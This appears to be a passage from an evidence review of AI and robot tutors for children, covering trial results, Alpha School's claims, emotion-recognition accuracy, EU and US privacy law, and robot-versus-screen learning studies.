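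The experiment by Contractor and Reyes comes closest. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an analytical essay about it. Only some were allowed to use ChatGPT. About a week later, all of them wrote another essay on the same subject without AI, this time weighing causes or comparing positions and supporting their argument with evidence. The second essays of students who had been allowed AI the first time were better by 0.24 standard deviations, and the difference was largest in their use of evidence.

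That result weakly supports the first lady's prediction, but the overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.083). The students also wrote about carbon capture, which they had already studied, and knowing more about it would improve their arguments without making them better thinkers. An essay on an unfamiliar subject would have been a stricter test.

How students used the AI seems to matter. Most asked it to explain things, but 9% of those who used it had it do the work. Those students' first essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than the essays of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. This group was only about seven people, and they chose how to use the tool, so the result is a hint at most. It agrees with what happened in Turkey. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of research by a company that sells such tools,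 similarly concludes that general chatbots without guardrails can damage critical thinking when they let students skip the struggle of acquiring a skill.

The Turkish pupils who used AI also overestimated how well they had done. Dolan reports that those with the standard chatbot thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with the guarded version thought they had done better than the textbook group. Both groups were wrong, and the false confidence AI gave them matters because knowing what you don't know is a large part of independent reasoning.

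Designers can build a tutor that makes pupils think before it helps them. LearnLM asked pupils how they had reached an answer, and most of the lecturers in the trial by Li and colleagues made students attempt a problem first. But when 1,414 of those students said what they valued in the AI, 49% mentioned practice or exam preparation and only 2% mentioned critical thinking. A well-designed tutor may improve reasoning, but the trials don't justify the speech's claim that it does so "predictably".

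### Alpha School and the promise of free time

The speech also promised children more time for friends, sport and other interests. Alpha School, Linda McMahon's favourite example, claims to have achieved something similar, with pupils doing two hours of academic work at the computer and spending the rest of the day on workshops and projects. The company says its pupils learn twice as fast as other children, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*, its publicity even includes the phrases "2.6X faster" and "Powered by AI (not teachers)".

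In The Post Millennial's *Linda McMahon praises Texas 'Alpha Schools'*, McMahon says that a teacher can "give a little extra instruction" to a child who falls behind. But according to The Texas Tribune (2026), the software teaches the lessons while the adults concentrate on motivation and emotional support.

Alpha bases its claims on the MAP tests, standardised tests of reading and maths that many American schools use. The company's website, 2 Hour Learning, says that almost all its kindergartners scored in the top 1% by the end of the year. Future of Education's *Alpha’s Mid-Year Report Card Is In. Here’s What the Data Actually Says* describes how Alpha's principal gave the school's 2025–26 results to two chatbots and asked them to compare the school with the country's most elite private schools. This is an odd way to evaluate a school, because the chatbots had only the data that the principal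 gave them, and nobody outside Alpha could check it. Robert Pondiscio, one of the critics whom Wexler cites in *The Alpha School Debate*, complains that Alpha has not opened its underlying data to independent reviewers.

Selection could easily explain the high scores. Most Alpha campuses charge between $40,000 and $75,000 a year, according to Jacobs, and children whose parents can pay that usually do well anywhere. Fast progress is harder to explain this way, because the publisher of the MAP tests provides norms for comparing a pupil's growth with that of others who started from a similar score. But selection can affect growth too. Ambitious parents may arrange extra lessons, and children who dislike working alone at a screen may leave.

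In Five Twelve Thirteen's *Alpha School's Secret Sauce*, a public-school teacher accepts that Alpha's pupils learn quickly, but argues that this is because the school has found out how to make children work hard at a personalised programme, and that "AI has nothing to do with it". If the teacher is right, a family that bought the software, or a robot to run it, would still lack the school's way of getting children to work hard.

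Unbound Academy, a free online charter school in Arizona, offers a rough test of Alpha's method. It opened in autumn 2025 with Alpha's two-hour programme and children from fourth to eighth grade. In *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, Meyer saw it as a chance to separate the effect of the method from the effect of selecting pupils, and Jacobs reports his conclusion that the results so far are disappointing. The test is imperfect because Unbound's pupils are at home and meet their teachers only on a screen. Their results might be poor because the families are more ordinary or because no adult from the school is in the room. Either way, Alpha's software doesn't produce Alpha's results by itself, and a child alone with Plato would be more like a pupil at Unbound than one at Alpha's Austin school.

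Officials in several states have turned down Alpha's applications to run publicly funded schools and called the model "untested", according to The Texas Tribune. That is a fair description. Researchers could test the model properly by comparing children who won and lost a lottery for places at a free Alpha school with a building and guides.

Even if Alpha is right about the two hours, its pupils' school day is different, and may well be better, but it isn't shorter. The trials don't show much time saved either. At Harvard the median student spent 49 minutes with the AI tutor, compared with an hour in class, but 30% of students took longer than an hour. In Taipei the adaptive group solved about as many problems as the other group but spent more time on them, and that extra time seems to account for almost all of the gain.

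### Would children use it?

Many children hardly use an AI tutor when nobody makes them. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in which elementary-school pupils had time set aside for an AI reading tutor. Nearly half of those who worked alone never opened it, and the others averaged between two and five minutes a week. The company that supplied it recommended at least 30 minutes a week, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). Some pupils had a helper beside them who encouraged them and dealt with technical problems but didn't teach. The helpers raised use by between one and four minutes a week, a large percentage increase that still left most children far short of the recommended time.

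The pupils in Tennessee did their maths exercises, because they had a daily session for them, but they mostly ignored the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low found that 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, but pupils wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. Many of their messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested question. This may be why Khanmigo added so little, and it means the trial is better evidence of children's habits than of how well the AI explains maths.

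The successful trials all had some way to keep pupils working. The Harvard trial had supervisors on Zoom, the Nigerian trial had teachers in the room, and the Taipei trial offered a certificate that counted towards university applications. For this, Plato, the robot in the speech, has only patience and constant availability, which Khanmigo also had.

Michael Pershan, a maths teacher, thinks better technology won't solve this. In Ferlazzo (2026), *Does Anyone Really Want Tech-Enabled ‘Personalized Learning’?*, he points out that the richest families could hire excellent human tutors instead of using schools, but almost none do. Bill Gates put half a billion dollars into promoting personalised learning and sent his daughters to the conventional private school he had attended. Pershan argues that parents want their children to learn among other children, and that most aren't looking for faster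 academic progress. He quotes Joe Liemandt of Alpha School, who says that only 10% of parents care about outstanding academic results.

The argument is persuasive against a tutor that replaces school, but weaker against Plato as Melania Trump described it, a tutor at home that a child might use after school. Rich families do hire tutors, as Pershan himself notes. Less wealthy parents would presumably like one too, given the strong support for tutoring in the National Parents Union's poll.

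But parents would be buying Plato, and their children would have to use it. A human tutor arrives at a set time, expects the homework to be done, and is visibly disappointed if it isn't. A child can leave a program closed without disappointing anyone. A robot that came and found the child might be harder to ignore, at least for the first few weeks. After that, a parent would probably have to keep an eye on the lesson, as the supervisors did at Harvard.

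## Can a machine tell how a pupil feels, and is it allowed to?

The adults who supervised the successful trials of AI tutors could also see when a pupil was lost or fed up. Plato, the robot teacher in Melania Trump's speech, would do this itself by adapting to a child's "emotional state". Machines can easily record a pupil's face, voice and pauses, but in recent tests they were poor at inferring feelings from them. The European Union bans emotion-recognition software in schools, with narrow exceptions, while the United States mostly leaves the decision to parents.

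### From a frown to a response

To adapt to a pupil's emotion, a machine has to sense a signal, infer a state such as confusion from it, and choose a response. If a ten-year-old frowns and stops talking while doing fractions with Plato at the kitchen table, the signals are her frown and her silence.

Plato's cameras would catch a pupil's frown only if she looked up, and children doing sums mostly look down. Its microphones might pick up her brother in the next room. The lesson record is more dependable. It would show that she had spent 40 seconds on a sum that usually takes her 10, and that her last two answers were wrong.

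Plato would have to work out what the frown and the pause mean. The girl may be confused, but she may also be concentrating, squinting into the sun or thinking about a quarrel at school. Only she knows, and at ten she may not be sure. Training the software involves the same problem, because the "right answers" it learns from are often other people's guesses about what a face shows.

Even if a machine correctly infers how a pupil feels, it still has to choose a response. Sidney D'Mello, Arthur Graesser and colleagues, who built the best-known emotion-sensitive tutor, found in later experiments that confusion can help students learn if they resolve it. A tutor that gave a hint at every sign of confusion could therefore do harm. If the girl is upset about the quarrel, she may want her mother, or to be left alone.

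### What does a face show?

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have their own facial expression. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But in one pooled analysis the review cites, the expected expression appeared in only about 19% of emotional events.

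Children's faces are no easier to read. One study in the review filmed families at home for four days and picked out situations likely to make a child angry, including homework and squabbles with siblings. The children scowled in about 16% of these situations, raised their voices in 42% and whined in 21%. A microphone would have been more useful than a camera for detecting their anger.

A tutor also needs to know how often people scowl when they aren't angry, but most of the studies didn't report this. Barrett and colleagues conclude that facial movements carry information, but that nobody can reliably infer a particular emotion from them without context.

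*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports more promising results. Researchers recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan as they watched 2,185 emotional videos. They could predict the average feeling about a video very accurately from the average facial reaction, but individuals varied a great deal. An average over many viewers would be useful to a film studio testing a trailer, but it would be little help in judging how the one child in front of Plato feels.

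The six emotions in the 2019 review include disgust but not confusion or boredom, which a tutor has more need to recognise. Confusion and boredom are unlikely to be easier to detect. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), a survey of AI models that take in pictures and sound as well as text, found that these models still have trouble with subtle negative states.

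### How accurate is the software?

Much research on facial expressions has used posed faces, as Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) complain in *Faking It Isn't Making It*. Testing software on posed faces can make it look far better than it is. In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) tested five widely used programs, all trained on adults, on pictures of children. The programs were right 66% to 96% of the time on posed studio portraits. On more varied photographs of children aged two to eight, they were right 49% to 64% of the time, while untrained adults average 66%.

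Spontaneous video was much harder. On one set of clips the programs scored between 30% and 42%, and a program that always answered "happy" would have scored 34%.

The programs were right about 69% of faces with a closed mouth but only 46% of those with an open one, because they tended to label a dropped jaw as surprise. That would matter a good deal in a lesson, because a child who is reading aloud or explaining a sum has an open mouth much of the time. The programs also did worse on South Asian children (53%) than on White (61%) or Black children (60%), though the comparison included only ten South Asian children. *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals* reports that facial cues are also less reliable for autistic children, whose expressions may not match what they feel.

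Hallmen and colleagues partly fixed this by retraining only the last stage of each program on labelled pictures of children, which raised accuracy on the varied photographs to between 81% and 87%. Most of the gain came from the first 10 to 25 children. But the improvement largely disappeared when they trained on some collections of pictures and tested on another, so a company would need examples from real lessons in pupils' homes. The labels also describe a child's expression, which may differ from what the child feels.

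General AI models can judge students' emotions from their faces without special training, but they have not done well at it either. *Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions* (Wang, Yang and Chen, 2025) tested two small models on 5,000 images of students watching lessons online. The models had to label each student as confused, distracted, happy, tired or neutral. They were right 51% and 55% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Both were good at spotting happy students but missed at least 98% of the distracted ones, and only one was reasonably good at spotting confusion.

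*Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, 2026) tested how well five older models could judge students' engagement. For individual students on a webcam, the models' answers agreed with human ratings barely more than chance. The models did much better with pictures of whole classrooms, where the ratings were based on visible behaviour such as raising a hand or using a phone. At home, Plato would have to judge individual students, which is the harder task. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the five models, also refused 98% of the requests to describe an individual student's face before rating engagement.

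The newest test, from *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026), gave seven models voices and surroundings as well as faces. It used 2,000 video clips, many with the face blurred or the sound removed, as might happen in a dim room or on a bad connection. The best model scored 46.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed emotions and false claims. Sound helped a lot when the face was unclear. All the models were better at describing the sights and sounds in the clips than at explaining their emotional meaning.

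Most of these models were small or old. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, especially at that last step, but even a better model can't detect a feeling that the child doesn't show.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose that a pupil is truly confused in 15% of the moments in a lesson. Suppose also that the detector is right 80% of the time in both directions: it notices 80% of the confused moments and correctly ignores 80% of the others. In 1,000 moments this gives:

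| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Not confused | 170 | 680 | 850 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

Of the 290 alarms, 120 are correct, or about 41%. Most are false because the child is not confused most of the time. If the detector were right 95% of the time, both when the child is confused and when the child is not, about 77% of alarms would be correct and nearly one in four would still be false.

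A second check helps if it is independent of the first. A second alarm from an equally good detector would then raise the chance that a pupil is really confused from 41% to about 74%. But if the girl is frowning because of the sun, a second look at her face will repeat the mistake. Her answer to the next sum would be a better check.

How much a false alarm matters depends on how the robot responds. Asking "Does that make sense?" takes only a few seconds, although a child who heard it 170 times for no reason would soon get annoyed. Explaining the whole topic again would be much worse. Plato could also ask her how she is getting on, which needs no camera, but she might say "fine" when she isn't, as children do with human teachers.

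### Does responding to emotion improve learning?

The classic work on this is AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation with an animated character on a screen. *AutoTutor Detects and Responds to Learners' Affective and Cognitive States* (D'Mello, Jackson and colleagues, 2008) describes a version that looked for boredom, confusion and frustration in the conversation and in the learner's posture and face. Its replies always blamed the material rather than the learner, according to The Hechinger Report's *Computer Tutors Can Read Students' Emotions*. To a learner who seemed bored, it might say, "This stuff can be kind of dull sometimes", and promise to help.

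In 2010 D'Mello, Graesser and colleagues published an experiment in which 84 university students learned about computers from either the emotion-sensitive AutoTutor or the ordinary one. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the emotion-sensitive version, but only in the second of two half-hour sessions, and those who already knew more didn't benefit. Beginners may need encouragement after struggling for a while, but students who are doing well may find sympathy a waste of time.

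This is encouraging for a tutor meant to help children who have fallen behind, but it is one small experiment with adults. It also can't show that detecting emotions helped, because the sensitive version was kinder overall, and kind remarks might have worked just as well at random moments. A fair test would give both groups the same remarks, timed by the detector for one group and at random for the other.

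A later trial suggests that a machine can help without looking at faces. In 2018 Kenneth Holstein and colleagues gave teachers glasses that displayed a symbol above each pupil, based on how the pupil was using maths software. One symbol meant that a pupil was stuck, another that the pupil had stopped working. The teacher, who knew the pupils, decided how to respond. In classes where teachers wore the glasses, weaker pupils learned more and the gap between them and stronger pupils narrowed.

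### The European ban

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems in workplaces and education institutions from using biometric data (measurements of a person's body or behaviour) to infer emotions. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* count facial expressions, voice, posture and the way someone types as biometric data. Inferring a mood from the content of written text is allowed, so a school's AI tutor could respond to a pupil who types "I'm so lost" but could not infer the same feeling from the pupil's face.

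Under the guidelines, software may detect that a pupil is smiling but may not infer that the pupil is happy. It may also detect tiredness, which counts as a physical state, but a school may not use it to infer interest or attention. So it could legally interpret a yawn as tiredness but not as boredom.

The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. A school could use emotion recognition to assist an autistic pupil, for example, but not to monitor pupils' general well-being or motivation.

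A Plato that a family bought for its own use would almost certainly fall outside the ban. Under the guidelines, a language-learning app that reads emotions is lawful outside an education institution but prohibited if a school requires students to use it. If a school set homework on Plato, the ban would probably apply even at home. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Dutch data protection authority already treats online and distance learning as covered. Home use would still be "high-risk" under the Act, which brings further duties that are not yet in force. The Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply everywhere.

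The Act cites the weak science behind emotion recognition, but Kupiec argues in *Teaching without emotions* that the main reason for the ban is the school's power over its pupils, who can hardly refuse to be watched or dispute the school's conclusions. On this view, a perfectly accurate system would be no more acceptable. Parents also have a great deal of power over a child, and a seven-year-old can't easily refuse a robot in the living room, but the law generally trusts parents to use that power in the child's interest.

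### What does American law require?

The United States has no national ban on reading pupils' emotions. The most relevant federal law for a robot at home is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which generally requires online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law. The FTC's stricter new COPPA rule took full effect on 22 April 2026, according to Dupree's *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*.

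Personal information now includes face templates and voiceprints, according to BBB National Programs' *Reminder*. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025) also lists gait patterns, which a robot that follows a child around the house could easily record. Photographs, video and recordings of a child's voice already counted. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule* reports that companies need separate consent to pass children's data to third parties and may not keep it indefinitely.

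These rules would restrain Plato's maker, but they wouldn't stop the robot from judging a child's mood once a parent had agreed. They also don't protect a thirteen-year-old, who may have more feelings to hide than a six-year-old. The FTC looks likely to enforce the rules. One commissioner called the agency "willing and eager" to enforce the new duties, according to Davis Polk's *FTC Prioritizes COPPA Enforcement*. In September 2025 the FTC acted against Apitor, a maker of robot toys, alleging that its app let another company collect children's locations without parental consent.

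School records come under a different law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, which applies to schools that receive federal education money. Parents may inspect their child's records, and schools generally need consent to disclose them, but a school can share them with a supplier that works under its control. If a classroom robot stored a note that a boy was "frustrated" in maths, that note could become part of his education record, and his parents could ask to see it. FERPA wouldn't cover a robot the family bought. The law is also fairly weak, since parents can't sue under it and the main penalty is the loss of federal funds.

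State laws fill some of the gaps. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before they collect face or voice data that can identify a person, and people can sue them if they don't. New York has barred its schools from buying or using facial recognition since 2023. That order concerns identifying pupils, so software that judges mood without identifying anyone may fall outside it.

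California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering Plato. It applies to AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. A patient tutor that remembered a child's moods could well qualify, but the reminder would rarely interrupt a lesson because few last three hours.

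### Would a child become attached to it?

Children form bonds with robots quickly. In a 2012 study, Peter Kahn and colleagues let 90 children and teenagers spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. An experimenter then put the robot in a closet while it protested that it was afraid of the dark. Afterwards, most participants said that Robovie had feelings and could be their friend. The fifteen-year-olds were less likely to say so than the younger children.

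Older children can become attached to software without a body. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion. About a third of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends. The survey can't show whether AI companions make teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers seek them out.

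Attachment isn't harmful in itself, but a robot, unlike a teddy bear, depends on a company to keep working. In December 2024 the maker of Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children aged five to ten, announced that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working. Some parents had to explain to crying children that their friend was going away. A company that stayed in business might be a greater worry, because it could profit from a child's reluctance to say goodbye. A robot tutor that can sense when a child is losing interest could use that information to improve the lesson or to keep the child talking.

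The same patience could help an anxious pupil. A boy who is afraid of looking stupid may not ask his teacher to explain something a third time in front of his classmates, but he might ask a machine. Joanne Jacobs's example of children reading to a robot also suggests this. In a 2014 study by Gale Lucas and colleagues, adults who talked to a computer-generated interviewer were less afraid to disclose things when they believed no human was controlling it.

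However, being calm with a robot doesn't make a child calm with people, and a boy who always practised with Plato could avoid the classroom discussions he needs to get used to. The benefit also depends on the child believing that nobody else is listening. Most parents in the National Parents Union's poll wanted, with good reason, to see their children's conversations with AI chatbots. But a boy who knows his mother will read the transcript may be as reluctant to tell Plato that he doesn't understand as he is to tell his teacher.

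## Do children learn more from a robot than from a screen?

Children usually learn about as much from a small robot as from the same lesson on a screen, though many like the robot better. Some studies have found that a robot's physical presence helps children learn, but the largest careful comparison did not. Hardly any of these studies used an adult-sized walking robot like Figure 03, so they are only indirect evidence about a humanoid such as Plato.

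Melania Trump gave no educational reason for Plato's human shape, but researchers have suggested several ways a robot's body might help a child learn.

### Why might a body help?

A robot in the room may hold a child's attention better than a character on a screen. In an OECD chapter on robot teachers, robotics researchers Belpaeme and Tanaka report that learners also comply more readily with a robot and stay motivated for longer. They think this is because the human brain responds strongly to anything that behaves socially, and even more strongly if it is a solid object.

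A robot can also use its body to direct attention. If it looks at or points to a triangle while naming it, the child knows which shape the word refers to. It can mime as well, for example by moving one hand behind the other to teach the word "behind".

Finally, a child may work harder for a companion. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of research on robots that adapt to their users, cites an experiment in which children felt more empathy for a physical robot than for the same robot on a screen. Some researchers have the robot play a pupil who needs help. According to Belpaeme and Tanaka, children put in more effort when they teach a machine, and weaker pupils benefit most, perhaps because they rarely get to be the one who knows more.

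But the same features can distract a child, who may watch the robot's arm instead of the sum. The appeal may also fade. In an early two-week trial of a robot that spoke English with schoolchildren, most of them lost interest. A machine that looks almost human can also be more disturbing than one that looks like a toy, an effect known as the uncanny valley. *Responsible Personalisation* raises the risk that a child who trusts a robot may also believe its mistakes. In one long study, people trusted a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones.

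### Compared with what?

The case for robots looks strong or weak depending on what they are compared with. If children taught by a robot do better than children who had no lessons, the lessons worked, but the robot's body may have contributed nothing. To measure the body's effect, researchers have to give another group the same lessons on a screen. A comparison with a human teacher shows whether the robot could do a teacher's job. For a family choosing between Plato and a tablet, the comparison with a screen matters most.

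Much of the optimism about robot tutors goes back to *Social robots for education*, a 2018 review by Belpaeme, Kennedy and colleagues. They concluded that robots had achieved results similar to those of human tutors on restricted tasks, largely because of their physical presence. The average learning gain was 0.70 standard deviations, which is large for education. But that figure is for the whole lesson, including exercises and feedback, so it doesn't by itself show how much the robot's physical presence added.

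A Dutch experiment published the next year separated the two. Vogt and colleagues (2019), in *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots*, studied 194 children aged five or six. The English lessons covered 34 words, such as "heavy", "behind" and "running", in seven sessions averaging 16 to 19 minutes each. One group learned from a tablet game with a small humanoid robot called NAO beside it, which explained the game, pointed at the screen and mimed each word. A second group had the same robot without the miming. A third had only the tablet, and the researchers hid the robot in a bag and played its voice through the tablet's speakers. The control group danced with the robot and had no English lessons.

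The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, including that the robot would beat the tablet. It didn't. A version of the paper covering 192 of the children gives these average scores:

| Group | Translation before (out of 34) | Translation after | Comprehension after (out of 54) | Comprehension 2 to 5 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that mimed | 3.4 | 7.5 | 29.3 | 30.5 |
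| Robot that didn't mime | 3.6 | 7.8 | 29.5 | 30.5 |
| Tablet only | 3.9 | 7.7 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| No lessons | 2.8 | 3.8 | 25.0 | 26.0 |

On the comprehension test, children who had lessons with a robot finished about 0.70 SD ahead of children who had no lessons, the same as the average gain in the 2018 review. Children who had lessons with only a tablet finished 0.67 SD ahead of the no-lesson group. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the lessons, but a study without the tablet group would have credited it to the robot.

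The experiment was not entirely fair to the robot, since the children did nearly everything on the tablet. Software at the time could not reliably understand young children's speech, so a researcher had to press a button to tell the robot that a child had spoken. Vogt and colleagues accept that a robot might teach better if it could talk freely and handle real objects. They also suspect that the robot distracted children from the game. The miming was a problem too, because NAO has only three fingers on each hand, which all move together, and the children saw its hands from an angle. NAO also mimed a word every time it said it, which made the lessons longer.

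### Other comparisons with a screen

Other studies disagree. *Responsible Personalisation* cites a 2012 experiment by Leyzberg and colleagues in which people learned more from a robot tutor in the room than from an on-screen version or a voice alone. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies with different results. In one, children aged four to six learned about the same amount from a robot, a tablet and an adult over two sessions, though they strongly preferred the robot. In the other, pre-school children who used a robot improved more in storytelling and word recognition over two months than those who used a tablet. That result is the best reason not to dismiss the value of a physical robot altogether, because two months is long enough for some of the novelty to wear off.

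Evidence from ordinary classrooms is thinner. *The use of social robots in classrooms* (2021) reviewed 23 studies from the previous two decades and found that they didn't show robots to be more effective than human teachers or other technology.

Ackermann, Henke and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent experiment, reported in *Physical embodiment and anthropomorphism of AI tutors*, with 56 students whose average age was nearly 18. All used the same tutoring software, which adapted to the emotions they reported. Some saw the tutor only as a robot on the screen, while others also had the physical robot in front of them. Those with the physical robot enjoyed the first half of the session slightly more, though the difference was statistically significant in only two of the four analyses. By the second half it had mostly disappeared, as one would expect if it came from novelty.

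The students with the physical robot also got further in the task, by 0.37 SD, but with so few students the difference could easily be due to chance. It is still larger than the gains in most trials of AI tutoring software, so a bigger study might find a real benefit. However, students who thought the robot tutor was more sociable did worse at the task, whether or not the robot was physical. A friendly tutor may distract students, or struggling students may pay more attention to how friendly the tutor is.

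*Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* (2026) compared a robot with a tablet for teaching elementary pupils how to settle other children's quarrels. Both groups improved by an average of 0.2 correct answers on a quiz. Only about a dozen children took part, so the equal gains are very weak evidence that the robot and the tablet teach equally well.

### Do language models change the picture?

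A robot that runs on a language model can hold a conversation, which the Dutch robot could not. Antony and colleagues put such a robot, called ELLA, in the homes of ten children aged four to six for eight days. Parents chose four words for their child to learn, such as "clumsy" or "sympathy", and the robot made up stories that used them, based on the child's favourite subjects. On average the children learned 2.6 of the four words. One girl later used two of her words, "Perseverance...and gumption!", to describe a character in a book who kept trying.

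This result is encouraging for the idea of a tutor at home, but every child had the robot, so the study can't show how much they would have learned from a tablet telling the same stories. Parents or siblings were present at most sessions, and some helped. The robot congratulated one six-year-old on answers that an older sibling had whispered to her.

The robot also had trouble with noise and interruptions at home. In noisy rooms it misheard children, told some of them they were wrong when they were right, and said goodbye to others who had asked for another story. Families moved it to a bedroom or told siblings to be quiet. After a story about an axolotl, a kind of salamander, a girl asked the robot to wait while she fetched her own toy axolotl. It kept asking questions while she was away, and when she held up the toy it went on defining "gumption". A good human tutor would have used the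 toy to teach the word. A robot could do that too if it could see the toy and understand why she had brought it, but so could a tablet with a camera.

*Teachy Mini* (2026) describes another robot with a language model, this one for university students. Its 24 participants used either a version designed to tutor responsibly or an ordinary one. They considered the first more responsible but did not learn significantly more from it. Since both versions had the same body, the experiment can't show what the body contributed.

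*Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent review, pools 66 studies with 3,468 participants. It finds an average benefit of 0.32 SD in social and emotional skills, such as communication and confidence, which doesn't show whether robots teach fractions well. Robots with generative AI had a larger average effect than conventional ones (0.47 against 0.31), and physical robots had a larger one than virtual ones (0.33 against 0.23), but either difference could be due to chance. Researchers have seldom studied virtual robots, the alternative a family would actually have, and only 8 of the 166 results came from them.

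### Reading aloud to a robot

Jacobs cited a New York Times report that children were less anxious reading to a robot than to a teacher. The report almost certainly refers to *Robotic reading companions can mitigate oral reading anxiety in children* (Wright, Vegesna and colleagues, 2025), in which the human listener was one of two young women from the research team, not a teacher.

Fifty-two children aged 8 to 11, from two schools, each read a passage aloud alone. They then read two passages to a small robot called Misty and two to the researcher. Half the children began with the robot and half with the researcher, and everyone did a puzzle in between to calm down. After each page, the robot or the researcher asked the child to repeat three words, choosing mispronounced ones if there were any. Neither told the child how to say them correctly.

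The researchers looked for three physical signs of anxiety and compared each with the child's reading alone:

- Tiny irregularities in the pitch of the voice, which increase when a person is nervous, rose by 0.148 percentage points with the human and fell by 0.021 with the robot.
- A ratio of slow to fast variations in heart rate, which tends to rise under stress, went up by 1.64 with the human and 0.95 with the robot.
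- The temperature of the skin around the eye, which also rises with anxiety, did not differ significantly. Only 35 children had usable readings, and some had just climbed several flights of stairs.

The children seem to have been calmer with the robot. Of the 27 who stated a preference, 21 chose to read to the robot, four to read alone and two to read to the human. One child said of the robot, "Even when I made a mistake, I knew it couldn't be mad at me".

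Their reading did not measurably improve. The children correctly answered an average of 6.5 out of ten questions about the passages after reading to the robot and 6.1 after reading to the human, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions tested their memory for details, and a single session is too short to show whether calmer practice improves reading. Wright and colleagues cite an earlier study in which children aged 10 to 12 who read to a robot at home for two weeks understood more and were more eager to read than children who followed a worksheet. Because that study didn't compare the robot with another kind of listener, it doesn't show that the listener needs a body.

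The anxiety study doesn't show that a robot works better than a screen either, because no child read to a tablet, which wouldn't have judged them either. Wright and colleagues cite research in which music students were most nervous playing for their instructors, less nervous playing for other students, and least nervous playing alone with a recording device. Based on earlier experiments, they expect a robot to do better than an on-screen character, but they did not test this.

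### Robots against human teachers

Studies that find a robot equal to a human usually limit what the human may do. *Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children* (Araguas, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) tested 62 French children aged three to six on naming body parts, copying movements and recognising emotions from postures. Half followed a NAO robot that an experimenter controlled by hand, and half followed a woman. Scores were similar on most tasks, but the older children gained more from the human when copying sequences of movements.

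But the woman wore a face mask because of Covid-19, stayed as neutral as she could and gave no encouragement or feedback, unlike a typical nursery teacher. The tasks also mostly measured what the children could already do, not what they learned. Vogt and colleagues say of their own lessons that a human who stuck to the robot's script might have done no better than the robot, but a skilled tutor would have adapted to each child. In another study, which Zhang and colleagues cite, pre-school children were more engaged in a game of "Simon Says" and a drawing activity when a human teacher led them than when a robot did.

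A robot may still be useful beside a teacher, which is the role Linda McMahon suggested for humanoids in July. Belpaeme and Tanaka describe an English course for girls of 12 and 13 in Iran, in which a small humanoid helped the teacher by demonstrating pronunciation and commenting on exercises. After five weeks, the 30 girls with the robot averaged 39.8 on a vocabulary test, compared with 30.5 for 16 girls who had only the teacher. That is a big difference, but some of it may be because the robot was new and exciting and the girls enjoyed the lessons more. A recording of a native speaker might also have helped in some of the same ways.

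### Does it help to look human?

The evidence gives no reason to think a more human-looking robot teaches better. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, robots that looked like cartoons, animals or toys had an average effect of 0.51 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for human-like ones. The difference could be due to chance, but it favors robots that look less human than Plato.

Children themselves want similar things. Flinders University's *Can robots help with reading?* (2025) describes a study that asked 35 children aged five to nine, five of them poor readers, to design a robot to read with. According to *Children with and without reading difficulty value robot reading* (2025), they wanted it to smile, play, talk and know a lot, and to be colourful, compact and customisable. The first four wishes are quite close to Plato, but the other three describe something more like a toy.

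Even a toy-like robot can disturb some children. Of the children who read to Misty but preferred another way of reading, three mentioned discomfort. One said, "It creeped me out", and another found its voice scary. Designers could give a robot a blank face to avoid an almost-human one, but then it couldn't use its eyes to show a child where to look.

A robot's size may matter as much as its face. According to Araguas and colleagues, NAO appears in 48% of studies of children and robots. It is 58 centimetres tall, so a five-year-old looks down at it. The same child might not be as relaxed, or learn as much, with a robot the size of an adult. The child might take it more seriously or might be frightened of it. The children in the Flinders study also asked for a compact companion, which a robot tall enough to use a kitchen worktop can't be.

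## Could a humanoid robot do this work in a home today?

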